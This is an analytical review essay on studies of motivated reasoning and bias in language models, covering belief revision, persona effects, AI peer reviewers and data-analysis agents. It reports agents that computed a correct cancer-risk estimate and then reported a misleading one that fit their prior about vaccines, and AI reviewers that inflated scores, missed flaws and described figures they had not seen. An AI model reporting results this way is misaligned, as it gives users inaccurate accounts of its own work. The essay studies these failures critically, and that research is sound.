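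Llama 4 Maverick gave up its own answer less often for famous subjects (54% of cases) than for obscure ones (85%), as one would expect if a stronger prior makes a model harder to sway. However, the second version of the prompt also stated that a new source disagreed, so the model's earlier answer may not account for the whole drop. Since the added sentences were false, resisting them was the right response.

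### Changing an answer as evidence arrives

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses invented words so that models can't rely on real-world knowledge. In a simplified example, a model learns that Kitylus are normally blue and that Atool is a Kitylu, and answers that Atool is blue. It then learns something that either supports this or makes Atool an exception, and answers again. A program works out the correct answer after each step.

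Most of the nine models did far better when new evidence supported their previous answer than when it contradicted it. On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when the new fact supported its previous "yes", but 3.5% of the time when the fact should have changed its answer to "no". That 94-point gap shrank to 25 points on a simpler task about categories and subcategories. GPT-5 mini had a gap of 67 points on the first task and practically none on the second.

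Several models could describe how the evidence affected the conclusion without changing their answer to match. GPT-5 mini correctly said 95.4% of the time that the contrary fact weakened the conclusion, but changed its answer only 20.3% of the time. These responses don't necessarily conflict in everyday language, because a weakened conclusion can still be more likely than not, but under the test's formal rules the exception determines the answer.

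Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias. But a model could get every supporting case right by repeating its last answer, while every contrary case required it to change its answer. The gap may therefore reflect a habit of repeating answers, or trouble with exceptions, more than attachment to a belief. A fairer comparison would include cases in which new evidence should change a model's "no" to "yes". Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, cut the gap on rules with exceptions from 67 points to 1 in Qwen3-32B, the only model tested both ways.

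Models appear to revise their beliefs much more readily when they give probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 real biology results and asked how likely a related hypothesis was, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene. On average, every model raised its estimate after supporting results and lowered it after contrary ones.

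The models changed their estimates too much. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's estimate with how much more often hypotheses turned out to be true after a change of that size. A slope of 1 in this comparison means the changes were about right, and a slope below 1 means they were too large. Every model's slope was below 1, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For Qwen3 answering without written reasoning, the slope was 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large on the log-odds scale the researchers used. The slope pools evidence for and against the model's starting view, so we can't tell from it whether models overreact more to evidence they already agree with.

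The models' estimates were also too low overall. This fits poorly with Lee's argument that models learn from the published literature to expect success, though a hypothesis about one gene is very different from a whole paper. The low estimates may not be a fault, because the researchers deliberately made half of the hypotheses true, probably a much higher share than in ordinary screening data.

### Policies with surprising effects

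Some true findings contradict what most people would guess. For example, when daycare centres in Israel began to fine parents for late pickup, more parents came late. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) collected 40 policy findings from economics and social science and classed each as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. Four models answered a question about each finding ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 answers.

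The prompts named the policy but contained no study or data, so the experiment measures what a model remembers or assumes, not how it reads evidence. It is still useful here because a contrary study would have to overcome the model's assumptions.

In 26 cases, the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. On these, asking them to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 points for obvious findings and by 13.8 points, from 70% to about 84%, for counter-intuitive ones. Yanjie He concludes that the reasoning often starts from the same intuition that caused the error and only partly overcomes it.

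That explanation calls for caution because, averaged over all five prompts, the models were as accurate on the counter-intuitive cases (69%) as on the obvious ones (68.2%). If intuition were the main obstacle, accuracy should have been lower on the counter-intuitive cases. The wording may be part of the problem. Each question asked what would have happened if the policy had *not* been introduced, so the right answer for the daycare fines is that lateness would have decreased. The wrong answer, "increase", can result from assuming that fines work, or from recognizing that they backfired but overlooking the word "not". Step-by-step reasoning should help prevent that oversight whether or not the finding is surprising.

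The classification is also shaky. Yanjie He made it personally, and three annotators who tried to predict the findings agreed only modestly with one another (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Only eight of the 26 cases were counter-intuitive.

### Giving the model somebody else's beliefs

One of the five prompts in the policy experiment gave the model the role of an experienced econometrician. Accuracy on the harder questions fell from 72% to 53.3%, mostly because the model kept answering "no significant change". A role can change a model's answers even when the prompt contains no opinion about the result.

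In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) used roles that do come with opinions. They gave eight models eight personas based on political and demographic attributes, and had them do two tasks taken from experiments on people. In one task, the models had to tell true news headlines from false ones. They did up to 9% worse with a persona than without one.

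The other task used numerical evidence about gun control, similar to Kahan and colleagues' table. Models with a political persona were "up to 90% more likely" to read the evidence correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. That figure is relative to the persona's success when the right answer went against its politics, so it doesn't mean that 90% of answers were biased or that accuracy differed by 90 percentage points. It is also the largest effect, not a typical one.

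"More likely" can also mean either a higher probability or higher odds. Suppose a persona correctly reads 40% of the tables that contradict its views. If its probability of success is 90% higher for tables that support them, it reads 76% of those correctly. If its odds are 90% higher, it reads about 56% correctly. Either gap would be a serious bias in a tool for reading evidence.

It is harder to say whose bias this is, because the result suits the persona rather than the model's own prior or a wish the user has expressed. A model that plays a committed partisan convincingly will misread tables as a partisan would, and in that sense it is following its instructions. Dash and colleagues found that prompts designed to remove the bias were largely ineffective, perhaps because the persona was still in place. The models may also have learned from published accounts how partisans respond to these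 tasks, much as gpt-oss-120B conformed when a prompt named Asch's experiment.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of American political opinion with ten models from five companies, without giving the models personas. The original researchers tried to motivate people through the text they read. For instance, some participants learned which party backed an energy law and that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, while others learned that they would have to justify their opinion of the law.

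The models didn't reproduce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues compared how models' and people's average support for a policy changed across the conditions of each study. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in one of the four studies, and several were near zero or negative. Many models also declined to answer, so only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four studies to allow a comparison. The refusals depended partly on which version of the text a model saw. Giving some of the models demographic profiles didn't reproduce the human pattern either.

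This doesn't refute the persona experiment. A model without a party has no affiliation to justify, so the instruction that motivates a person may have no effect on it. The gun-control table also has a correct answer, unlike the question of whether to support an energy law. A poor match with people isn't evidence that a model is unbiased, since its biases could follow a different pattern.

In two of the four studies, people and models rated how strong the arguments for and against a policy were, which is close to rating quality. Across conditions, people's average support for a policy correlated with their ratings of the arguments at 0.79 and 0.90, while the models' correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. Pate and colleagues treat the models' weaker link as inconsistency. It might also be partly a good sign, because people often rate an argument as strong when they already like its conclusion.

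## Language models as peer reviewers

A double standard should be easiest to detect in peer review, because reviewing a study requires grading its methods and summarising it doesn't. Mahoney found one in human reviewers in the 1970s, using five versions of one manuscript. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test of language models, which would reverse a paper's findings (or turn a positive result into a null one), keep the methods the same and compare the scores a model gives those methods. So it isn't known whether AI reviewers mark down a study's methods because of its conclusion.

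An experiment that reverses a study's result would be fairly cheap to run, and AI reviews are already common. Lee cites an analysis that flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. But researchers have mostly changed things other than the result, such as the wording around it, the author's university or a detail of the experimental design.

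### Weakening a result but keeping the conclusion

In the closest experiment, Dycke and Gurevych planted flaws in 133 accepted papers on machine learning and language processing. They used GPT-4o mini to break the link between evidence and claims in three ways. One type of edit negated or weakened a result but left the conclusion unchanged. In one paper, for example, the edit lowered ChatGPT's consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807. The other two types left the results alone but overstated what they showed, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. For comparison, they also made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling. A dozen automatic reviewers, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then reviewed the papers.

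For every reviewer, the flaws had no significantly larger effect than the harmless edits on the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive comments or the overall score, although they should have made the reviews more critical. Dycke and Gurevych also ranked the reviewers by how much more they reacted to flaws than to harmless edits, measured in standard deviations of their reactions to the harmless edits. The most responsive real reviewer scored 0.13, compared with 1.70 for the artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw.

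This isn't evidence that AI reviewers judge fairly whatever the result. A fair reviewer should object when a paper's conclusion no longer follows from its results, but these reviewers mostly missed the contradiction. The researchers also pooled the three kinds of edit and didn't select results by whether the models would have predicted them. The models they tested are now old.

*ReviewerGPT?* contains an earlier and much smaller test, which the researchers labelled "positive result bias". They showed GPT-4 two abstracts about coffee and walking speed and asked which one a conference should accept. One reported a study of 342 people, a sample size based on a pilot study and simulations, and its result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.05001). In all three attempts, GPT-4 chose the other abstract, which the researchers considered weaker. Because the abstracts differed in both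 sample size and result, it's unclear whether GPT-4 favoured a positive finding or misjudged the sample.

*Caught in the Web of Words* makes a cleaner comparison, though its models acted as readers and not as reviewers. They judged medical abstracts with spin to be more rigorous than versions without it. The original abstracts reported 30 cancer trials that found no significant effect on their main outcomes, but presented the treatment favorably anyway. An earlier team had removed the spin from each abstract by hand, keeping the length within 25 words of the original. Labels such as "treatment A" replaced the treatments' names, so a model's prior about a particular drug couldn't explain the difference.

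### The same science in different words

Several research teams have found that AI reviewers score a paper differently when its wording changes but the evidence doesn't. *Style over Substance?* tested this with 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and a cautious one. For example, a task that "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version "appears challenging" in the cautious one. Six models reviewed each version separately and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a score above 4.5 as an acceptance.

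| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average score, confident / cautious | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
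| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models preferred confident writing. The differences in average score are small, but they can decide the outcome for a paper near the threshold. Gemini's preference may look weak partly because its scores vary so much. Its repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for four of the other models.

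The team also had Claude rewrite every paper twice, once in the style of a native English speaker and once in the style of a non-native speaker. None of the models significantly preferred either version, so the reviewers weren't simply reacting to being given a rewritten paper.

It's less clear whether the models raise scores for confidence or lower them for caution. All six scored the cautious version below the original paper, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident version significantly above it. This may reflect a penalty for caution, or it may be because the cautious rewrites changed the wording more. They raised the number of hedging expressions per thousand words from 1.5 to 13.6, while the confident rewrites raised expressions of certainty only from 1.9 to 3.2.

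Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested which aspects of presentation matter most. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR submissions, changing one of six aspects at a time in a favourable or an unfavourable direction. Five models then reviewed the rewritten papers. How a paper framed its evidence made the largest difference. The favourable versions emphasised the comparisons and patterns in the results, while the unfavourable ones played down any advantage over rival methods. On average, the favourable framing raised the overall rating by 0.29 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 0.30. The share of reviews that rated the paper acceptable (6 or higher) differed by 13 percentage points.

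The framing of evidence affected the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation. This finding bears most closely on a double standard, because reviewers grade a study's methods under soundness. Although both versions described the same experiments, the framing of the results influenced the grade for the methods.

Some of that may be fair, because some of the unfavourable versions may have made the evidence harder to assess. The rewriting models could change captions, tables and the way the paper presented its results. They had instructions to preserve the scientific content, but the automatic checks covered items such as citations, labels and code, not meaning.

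Li and colleagues also report that rewriting tended to raise the scores of papers that initially scored low and lower the scores of those that initially scored high. Chance would produce at least part of this pattern. A paper that got an unusually harsh review the first time will probably get a milder one the second time, even if its text is unchanged.

Rewriting a paper can also change its score, whichever direction the rewrite takes. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to mark papers down after GPT-5.5 had rewritten them, even when the rewrite was favourable. Other models may overrate machine-written prose. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored papers written by language models above papers written by people. Human judges who compared the 15 pairs with the largest score differences preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the model's paper in 33.3%. Anyone who uses a language model to reverse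 a paper's result should therefore have it rewrite both versions, because otherwise the reviewer may be responding to who wrote the text.

The wording experiments suggest that AI reviewers would probably give null papers lower grades than positive papers with the same methods, as Emerson's human reviewers did, even if they had no prior belief about the topic. Researchers usually report null results cautiously ("we found no evidence that...") and have no winning comparison to emphasise. But "paper beats screens" and "screens beat paper" can be stated equally confidently and clearly, so if a model graded the methods differently in those two versions, a preference for confident writing couldn't explain it. The wording experiments are therefore a reason to worry about null results in general, but little evidence of how a model treats results that contradict its beliefs.

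### Who wrote the paper, and what kind of study it is

Howell and colleagues found that a university's name can also influence GPT-4o-mini's reviews. They gave the model the author's name and institution alongside the paper, and asked for a single score from 1 to 100 covering novelty, rigour, correctness, clarity and contribution. Because one score covered all of these, we can't tell from the lower scores for less prestigious universities whether the model rated the methods as worse or the contribution as smaller. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that two more advanced models favoured prestigious institutions and penalised cautious writing when reviewing real conference papers.

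A reader might defend some use of an author's prestige to guess whether a study has hidden faults. Even then, prestige should affect judgments of the original study and the version with the reversed conclusion about equally, because the author is the same.

Models may also favour certain subjects and research methods. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reports that language models tended to give above-average quality scores to articles on some topics in the life and health sciences and below-average scores to articles on others. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-120B shared some of these preferences, so using several models wouldn't necessarily cancel them out. The pattern changed when the models read the full text instead of the title and abstract. The researchers had no expert scores for comparison, so the models may simply have agreed with experts about which topics attract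 better work.

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) cites a study of tourism research in which ChatGPT tended to score papers with complex statistics higher and survey research lower. In library and information science, models seemed to favour experiments, algorithms and technical terms. These are correlations across different papers, and papers with complex statistics may really be better on average.

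A model's preference for certain methods could easily be mistaken for a bias about conclusions. Suppose most surveys of students favour paper and most laboratory experiments favour screens. A model that marks down surveys would then be harsher on studies that favour paper, even if it had no view on which is better. Comparing reviews of published studies can't separate these explanations, but reversing the result of a single survey can, because the method stays the same.

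### Do models notice flaws in the methods?

A reviewer that favors a study's conclusion can't choose to overlook a flaw it hasn't noticed. How well models detect flaws therefore affects how often they can apply this kind of double standard.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether language models can detect flaws in a study's methods, using 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. They took experiments from well-regarded machine learning papers and had a language model describe each one as a proposal, without results. The model then added a single flaw to a copy, typically by changing about 2% of the text. The flawed proposal might tune one method more than the method it is compared with, or let information from the test data leak into training. The models being tested were given both proposals and had to pick the more methodologically sound one.

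Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it chose the original both times. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 43%. These figures probably somewhat understate the models' ability. The researchers had removed pairs that were easy for a panel of models, and they estimate from a check by people with graduate training that only 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw.

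However, real reviewers don't get a sound copy of the paper to compare with, so the more relevant test for peer review is having the models score each plan by itself, from 0 to 100. All of them did worse on this test, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 was again the best, but it gave the original the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs (counting ties as half), where guessing would give 50%.

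The order of the plans also affected the models' choices. When a model got only one order right, it was usually the one that showed the sound plan first. Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single presentations but got both orders right only 43% of the time. Lucky guessing doesn't explain most of its correct choices. Another model compared Opus 4.6's explanations with the planted flaws and judged that 92% of them identified the flaw. So Opus 4.6 could often find the problem but still chose the flawed plan when it read that plan first.

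In one example, the flawed plan left failed cases out of the calculation of a win rate. The model wrote that this "raises a red flag" when it had read the sound plan first, but praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect of interest when it had read the flawed plan first. Similarly, in the death penalty experiment, one supporter praised a choice of states and another criticised it. The model's verdict changed with the order of the plans rather than with a study's conclusion. Still, the example shows that a model can argue fluently for either verdict on the same feature, which is one requirement for a double standard.

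Some other mistakes came from judging by appearances. The models sometimes treated common practice as proof that a method was valid, or mistook extra detail for rigour. One model acknowledged that a plan leaked information but preferred that plan because it disclosed the leak.

On a harder set of 896 pairs, telling Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one of the two plans contained a flaw helped them find it, and naming the type of flaw helped them further. Models evidently find more flaws when they look harder. If an unwelcome result made a model look harder, as it does with people, the model would probably find more real flaws in unwelcome studies.

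In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reject weak research proposals. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, removed the results, and asked 12 models to rate each one's soundness as high or low. They compared these ratings with the soundness scores that ICLR's human reviewers had given the full papers. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved on average 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the weak ones.

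The human reviewers who gave the reference scores had seen the results, and Mahoney's experiment suggests that a disappointing result can lower people's opinion of the methods. Some proposals may therefore count as weak only because the experiment turned out badly. To address this, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound, so the models probably are lenient.

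Models can detect some flaws in methods, though. When Ho and colleagues edited 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Models seem to catch gross errors much more easily than subtle ones. But *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers missed errors, inflated their scores and described figures they hadn't been given.

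Lee suspects that training on records of failed experiments would make models better at spotting bad research, but hasn't tested this.

### Why a lenient reviewer can look impartial

If a lenient model adds two points to every paper's grade, whatever the paper's conclusion, the difference between its grades for the two versions of a study stays the same.

Language models' leniency as reviewers is well documented. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that they gave higher ratings than human reviewers did. The researchers also searched reviews of ICLR papers for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "suitable for publication", and found them in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people. Leniency could be a serious problem for a conference, but it isn't evidence that models rate a paper higher for reaching a particular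 conclusion.

The proposals in SoundnessBench contained no results, so conclusions can't explain why the models approved so many. Hiding a study's results would keep a reviewer from judging its methods by the outcome, but it wouldn't make the models less lenient.

However, leniency can hide a double standard. LLaMA 3.3 approved 98% of the weak proposals and 99.4% of the sound ones, so a bias toward one conclusion could barely show in its approval rates. Equal approval rates for studies with opposite conclusions are reassuring only if the reviewer also rejects a fair number of weak studies.

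In the experiment on confident writing, for example, Gemma 3 gave the confident version a higher score than the cautious one in 52% of papers and a lower score in only 9%. But its average scores were so far above the acceptance threshold that its decision almost never changed.

Failing to notice flaws hides a double standard in much the same way. A reviewer might report only half the flaws it notices when it likes a paper's conclusion, and all of them when it doesn't. If it notices 90% of flaws, it reports 45% of them in papers whose conclusions it likes and 90% in the others. A test with around 20 flawed papers of each kind would probably reveal the bias. If a reviewer with the same double standard notices only 10% of flaws, it reports 5% and 10%, and a test would need more than 400 flawed papers of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

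Ho and colleagues tried a second, stricter prompt that told the models to rate a proposal low in soundness unless it was clearly strong. The table shows the share of proposals that the models approved.

| | Sound, ordinary prompt | Weak, ordinary prompt | Sound, strict prompt | Weak, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 91.8% | 74.0% | 36.2% | 19.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 76.1% | 60.7% |
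| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 66.4% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the strict prompt, the models approved far fewer weak proposals, but their approvals of sound ones fell by about as much. The difference between the approval rates for sound and weak proposals was 17.8 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 16.3 with the strict one. On average, the models became harsher without getting better at telling good proposals from bad. But the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 did improve, while GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, so it would pass any test that compared only its approval rates for opposite conclusions.

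A strict prompt doesn't necessarily reduce the influence of irrelevant details either. Li and colleagues also used one that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the models not to reward presentation unless it affected the science. It lowered the overall rating by 1.36 points on average, but it clearly didn't remove the effect of framing. The average difference between favourably and unfavourably framed evidence was 0.72 points with the strict prompt, compared with 0.46 with the ordinary one. This increase wasn't consistent across models and types of rewriting, so Li and colleagues don't conclude that strictness makes the effect worse.

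Better reviewers could make a double standard more visible. If a new model notices far more flaws than the old one but is just as likely to excuse them when it favors the conclusion, the difference between its reviews of favored and disfavored studies will grow. A tester who measured only that difference might think the new model was more biased, when it had only become better at finding flaws.

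## Data analysis by agents: the model's own beliefs and the decision to stop

An agent that analyses data produces the result, so it can bias the result itself, whereas a biased reviewer can only misjudge it. The agent can do this even if each step is honest, by checking unwelcome answers more often than welcome ones.

### What one more look does

Suppose an agent's prior favours paper over screens, and it analyses a reading study in which the two formats do equally well. Any one analysis favours paper half the time by chance. The agent reports its first analysis if that favours paper; otherwise it runs a second, independent analysis and reports that one, whatever the result. It will then report a win for paper 75% of the time (50% from the first analysis, plus half of the remaining 50%). Allowing a third independent analysis when the first two favour screens raises this to 87.5%.

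Two analyses of the same data are rarely independent, which weakens the effect. If the second analysis agrees with the first 80% of the time, the agent reports a win for paper in 60% of cases.

An overall count of errors can hide this bias completely. Suppose one format is better, and each independent analysis identifies it 80% of the time. An agent that rechecks only when its first analysis favors screens, and then accepts the second result, will be right 96% of the time if paper is better but only 64% of the time if screens are. If each case is equally common, the agent is right 80% of the time overall, the same as an agent that never rechecks.

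Repeated significance tests cause a related problem even when the analyst has no preferred conclusion. If a psychologist tests the data after every 100 students, up to 500, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, not 5%. With ten tests it is about 19%. Five tests on separate groups of students would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 14% when each test reuses the earlier students' data.

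*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains the Stopping Rule Principle, under which a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, and so stays valid whatever made the researcher stop collecting data. But the principle applies only when the conclusion uses all the data, so it doesn't protect a reader who sees one of an agent's two analyses and never learns about the other.

Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe an agent that helps staff at Meta interpret online experiments. Checking another metric or time window used to take an analyst hours and now takes seconds. The researchers audit finished sessions for several warning signs, including proposals to extend an experiment after someone has seen its results.

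### The same data under three labels

Yang tested whether agents' priors affect their analyses by giving them synthetic datasets and changing only what the numbers were supposed to be about. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. There were three tasks, each with three labels:

| Question | Less plausible to the agents | Neutral | More plausible to the agents | Correct answer |
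|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the exposure cause throat cancer? | COVID-19 vaccination | Exposure X | Alcohol | Yes |
| Did fraud shift the election margin by more than 0.5 points? | United States, 2024 | Country X | Venezuela, 2024 | Yes (about 0.9 points) |
| Will the attacker probably win decisively in 2028? | China against Taiwan | State A against an island state | Turkey against Cyprus | Yes (58% likely) |

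Yang made ten versions of each dataset, and every agent analysed every version five times under each label. That makes 1,800 runs, or 50 for each agent on each labelled task. The agents could write and run code but couldn't search the web. They had to give an estimate and a yes-or-no answer, and the instructions didn't favour either answer.

Before the experiment, Yang had measured the agents' priors with the paired comparisons described earlier. From the agents' choices, Yang calculated a strength, θ, for each claim:

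P(agent picks claim A over claim B) = exp(θ_A) ÷ (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

All four agents ranked alcohol as the most likely cause of throat cancer and the vaccine as the least likely. They also ranked fraud as more likely in Venezuela than in the United States, and a Turkish victory as more likely than a Chinese one. The rankings followed the expected order, except that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the unnamed states last.

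Because these strengths aren't probabilities, we can't calculate how much the conclusions could differ under fair updating. An agent that always picks alcohol over the vaccine might give them probabilities of 95% and 1%, or 3% and 2%.

The medical dataset contains 20,000 invented patient records, in which the exposure causes cancer. An analyst who adjusts for patients' characteristics and health before the exposure gets an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, meaning the exposure raises the odds of cancer by 80% to 90%. But the records also include doctor's visits and medication during the follow-up period, and adjusting for those is a mistake. If an exposure makes people ill, and ill people see doctors more often, comparing people with the same number of visits removes part of the exposure's harm from the estimate. Some analyses that include these variables find no effect, or a protective one.

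GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful in all 50 runs when it was labeled as alcohol, but in only 6 of 50 when it was labeled as a vaccine. That gap is 88 percentage points, compared with 84 for Opus and 70 for Gemini. All three models' average odds ratios were also lower for the vaccine. The same tendency was weaker in the other two tasks.

Across the 12 combinations of agent and task, conclusions differed more where priors differed more. This is only limited evidence that priors influenced the conclusions, because the medical task had the biggest differences in both and differed from the other tasks in many other ways.

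Some of the gap in the yes-or-no answers could be rational. Yang asked the agent for its "best causal interpretation", and an analyst with good reason to think vaccines don't cause cancer should want more than one dataset before saying they do. But the odds ratio is supposed to describe this dataset, so a prior belief about vaccines shouldn't change how the agent calculates it.

### After the agents had found the right model

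To find out how the estimates came to differ, Yang examined what each agent did after it first fitted the correct model. The table gives how many more commands the agent ran, how often the last model it fitted was misleading (adjusted for follow-up visits or medication), and how often it chose a misleading model as its final answer. In each cell, the first figure is for alcohol and the second is for the vaccine.

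| Dataset and agent | Further commands | Misleading model fitted last | Misleading model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harm: Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.08 / 4.48 | 26% / 52% | 6% / 66% |
| Real harm: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.96 / 19.24 | 4% / 10% | 0% / 8% |
| Real harm: GLM-5.2 | 1.92 / 4.18 | 4% / 52% | 40% / 72% |
| Real harm: GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.98 / 5.18 | 8% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| No effect: Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.65 / 1.52 | 8% / 4% | 0% / 0% |
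| No effect: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.56 / 14.24 | 20% / 6% | 12% / 0% |
| No effect: GLM-5.2 | 3.67 / 3.22 | 22% / 4% | 20% / 0% |
| No effect: GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.80 / 5.14 | 2% / 12% | 0% / 0% |

When the harmful exposure was alcohol, Opus usually stopped soon after fitting the correct model. When it was the vaccine, Opus ran about four times as many commands after fitting that model and preferred a misleading specification in 33 of 50 runs, compared with 3 of 50 for alcohol. In the vaccine runs, it seems that Opus often calculated the right answer, continued the analysis and then reported a different answer.

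The lower half of the table covers another 600 analyses, which Yang ran on a second medical dataset. In this dataset the exposure has no effect, and the correct model shows none, but adjusting for follow-up visits and medication now makes the exposure look harmful. The correct result therefore agrees with the agents' prior about vaccines and contradicts their prior about alcohol. If the agents favored results that match their priors, they should now search longer in the alcohol data and prefer the misleading specifications there.

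Some of the differences reversed. Opus, Gemini and GLM-5.2 had all been more likely to finish on a misleading model for the vaccine, and all three were now more likely to do so for alcohol. Gemini and GLM-5.2 also preferred misleading specifications only for alcohol. But Opus didn't prefer one under either label, so its 60-point difference disappeared instead of reversing. The difference in the number of further commands reversed for three agents, although for Opus it was negligible (1.65 against 1.52).

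The agents still reached different conclusions about alcohol and the vaccine, with gaps of 24 points for Opus, 44 for Gemini and 56 for GLM-5.2. The errors were now mostly about alcohol, which GLM-5.2 called harmful in 74% of runs. Opus called alcohol harmful in 24% of runs and never called the vaccine harmful, although its average odds ratio was nearly the same for both. This looks more like Opus interpreting similar estimates differently because of its prior beliefs than like a biased analysis. Alcohol does cause throat cancer, although these invented records don't show it.

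Gemini's results show that the choice of specification can't fully explain the wrong answers in the first dataset either. Its 70-point gap means that it answered "no" in at least 70% of the vaccine runs, but it preferred a misleading specification in only 8% of them. Most of its wrong answers must have another cause, perhaps how it interpreted an estimate it had calculated properly.

Yang describes the evidence that labels affect conclusions as strong and the evidence for motivated reasoning as only suggestive. A rational analyst and a motivated one can reach the same conclusion, so the case for motivated reasoning depends on the logs. The pattern in the logs is clearest in the medical task and weaker in the other two, and even in the medical task, parts of it didn't reverse.

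### Might the labels justify different analyses?

The agents may have known something about vaccination that made the misleading adjustment look right. People who get vaccinated may also see doctors more often for other reasons, and doctors find more cancers in patients they see often. An analyst worried about this could reasonably consider adjusting for doctor visits in a vaccine study but not in a study of alcohol.

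Yang replies that an analyst who reasoned this way would treat the vaccine data alike in both sets, because the label is the same. But when adjusting for visits and medication made the vaccine look safer, Opus preferred to adjust in 66% of runs and GLM-5.2 in 72%. Neither agent ever preferred to adjust when doing so made the vaccine look more dangerous. Fixed beliefs about who sees doctors can't easily explain this difference.

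The model's own beliefs might explain a smaller part of the pattern. Opus tried a misleading specification more often for the vaccine than for alcohol, both when there was harm (86% against 73%) and when there wasn't (68% against 51%). It may already have had a reason to examine doctor's visits in vaccine studies, and then decided whether to keep the adjustment based on the result.

An agent could also have had a good reason to treat the two sets differently. To reverse the effect of the adjustment, Yang had to change how visits and medication were related to the other variables, and the agent may have noticed those relationships. An experiment could test this by letting agents explore the same data but hiding every estimate of the exposure's effect until they had chosen a statistical model. If Opus still chose differently for the two sets, the estimates couldn't be the reason.

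The extra commands are weak evidence by themselves, since a surprising result is a fair reason to look for a hidden fault. But the fault in the misleading specifications wasn't hidden, because the data description stated under every label that the visits and medication came from the follow-up period.

### The agent that kept to one rule

GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred a misleading specification in its 200 alcohol and vaccine runs. Its yes-or-no answers didn't depend on the label in the first medical experiment or the geopolitical task, and depended on it only a little in the election task. It did have a prior, since it ranked alcohol above the vaccine as the other models did. Yang read its logs and found that it often applied a fixed analytical rule whether or not the intermediate results fitted its prior.

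Although GPT-5.6 Sol was consistent, it still made errors. When the data contained no effect, it wrongly reported harm in 26% of runs for the vaccine, 40% for the unnamed exposure and 32% for alcohol. These errors don't follow its prior beliefs, but they would mislead a user just as much as errors that did.

### Clearer instructions

Yang also tested whether agents rely less on their priors when the task leaves them less to decide. This experiment used GLM-5.2 and the data in which the exposure was harmful. One version of the task added a sentence giving the aim, which was to estimate the exposure's total causal effect. A second version also stated more plainly that the visits and medication came after the exposure.

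| Instructions | Harm found, vaccine | Harm found, alcohol | Gap in conclusions | Gap in odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 100% | 88 points | 0.41 |
| Aim stated | 28% | 100% | 72 points | 0.33 |
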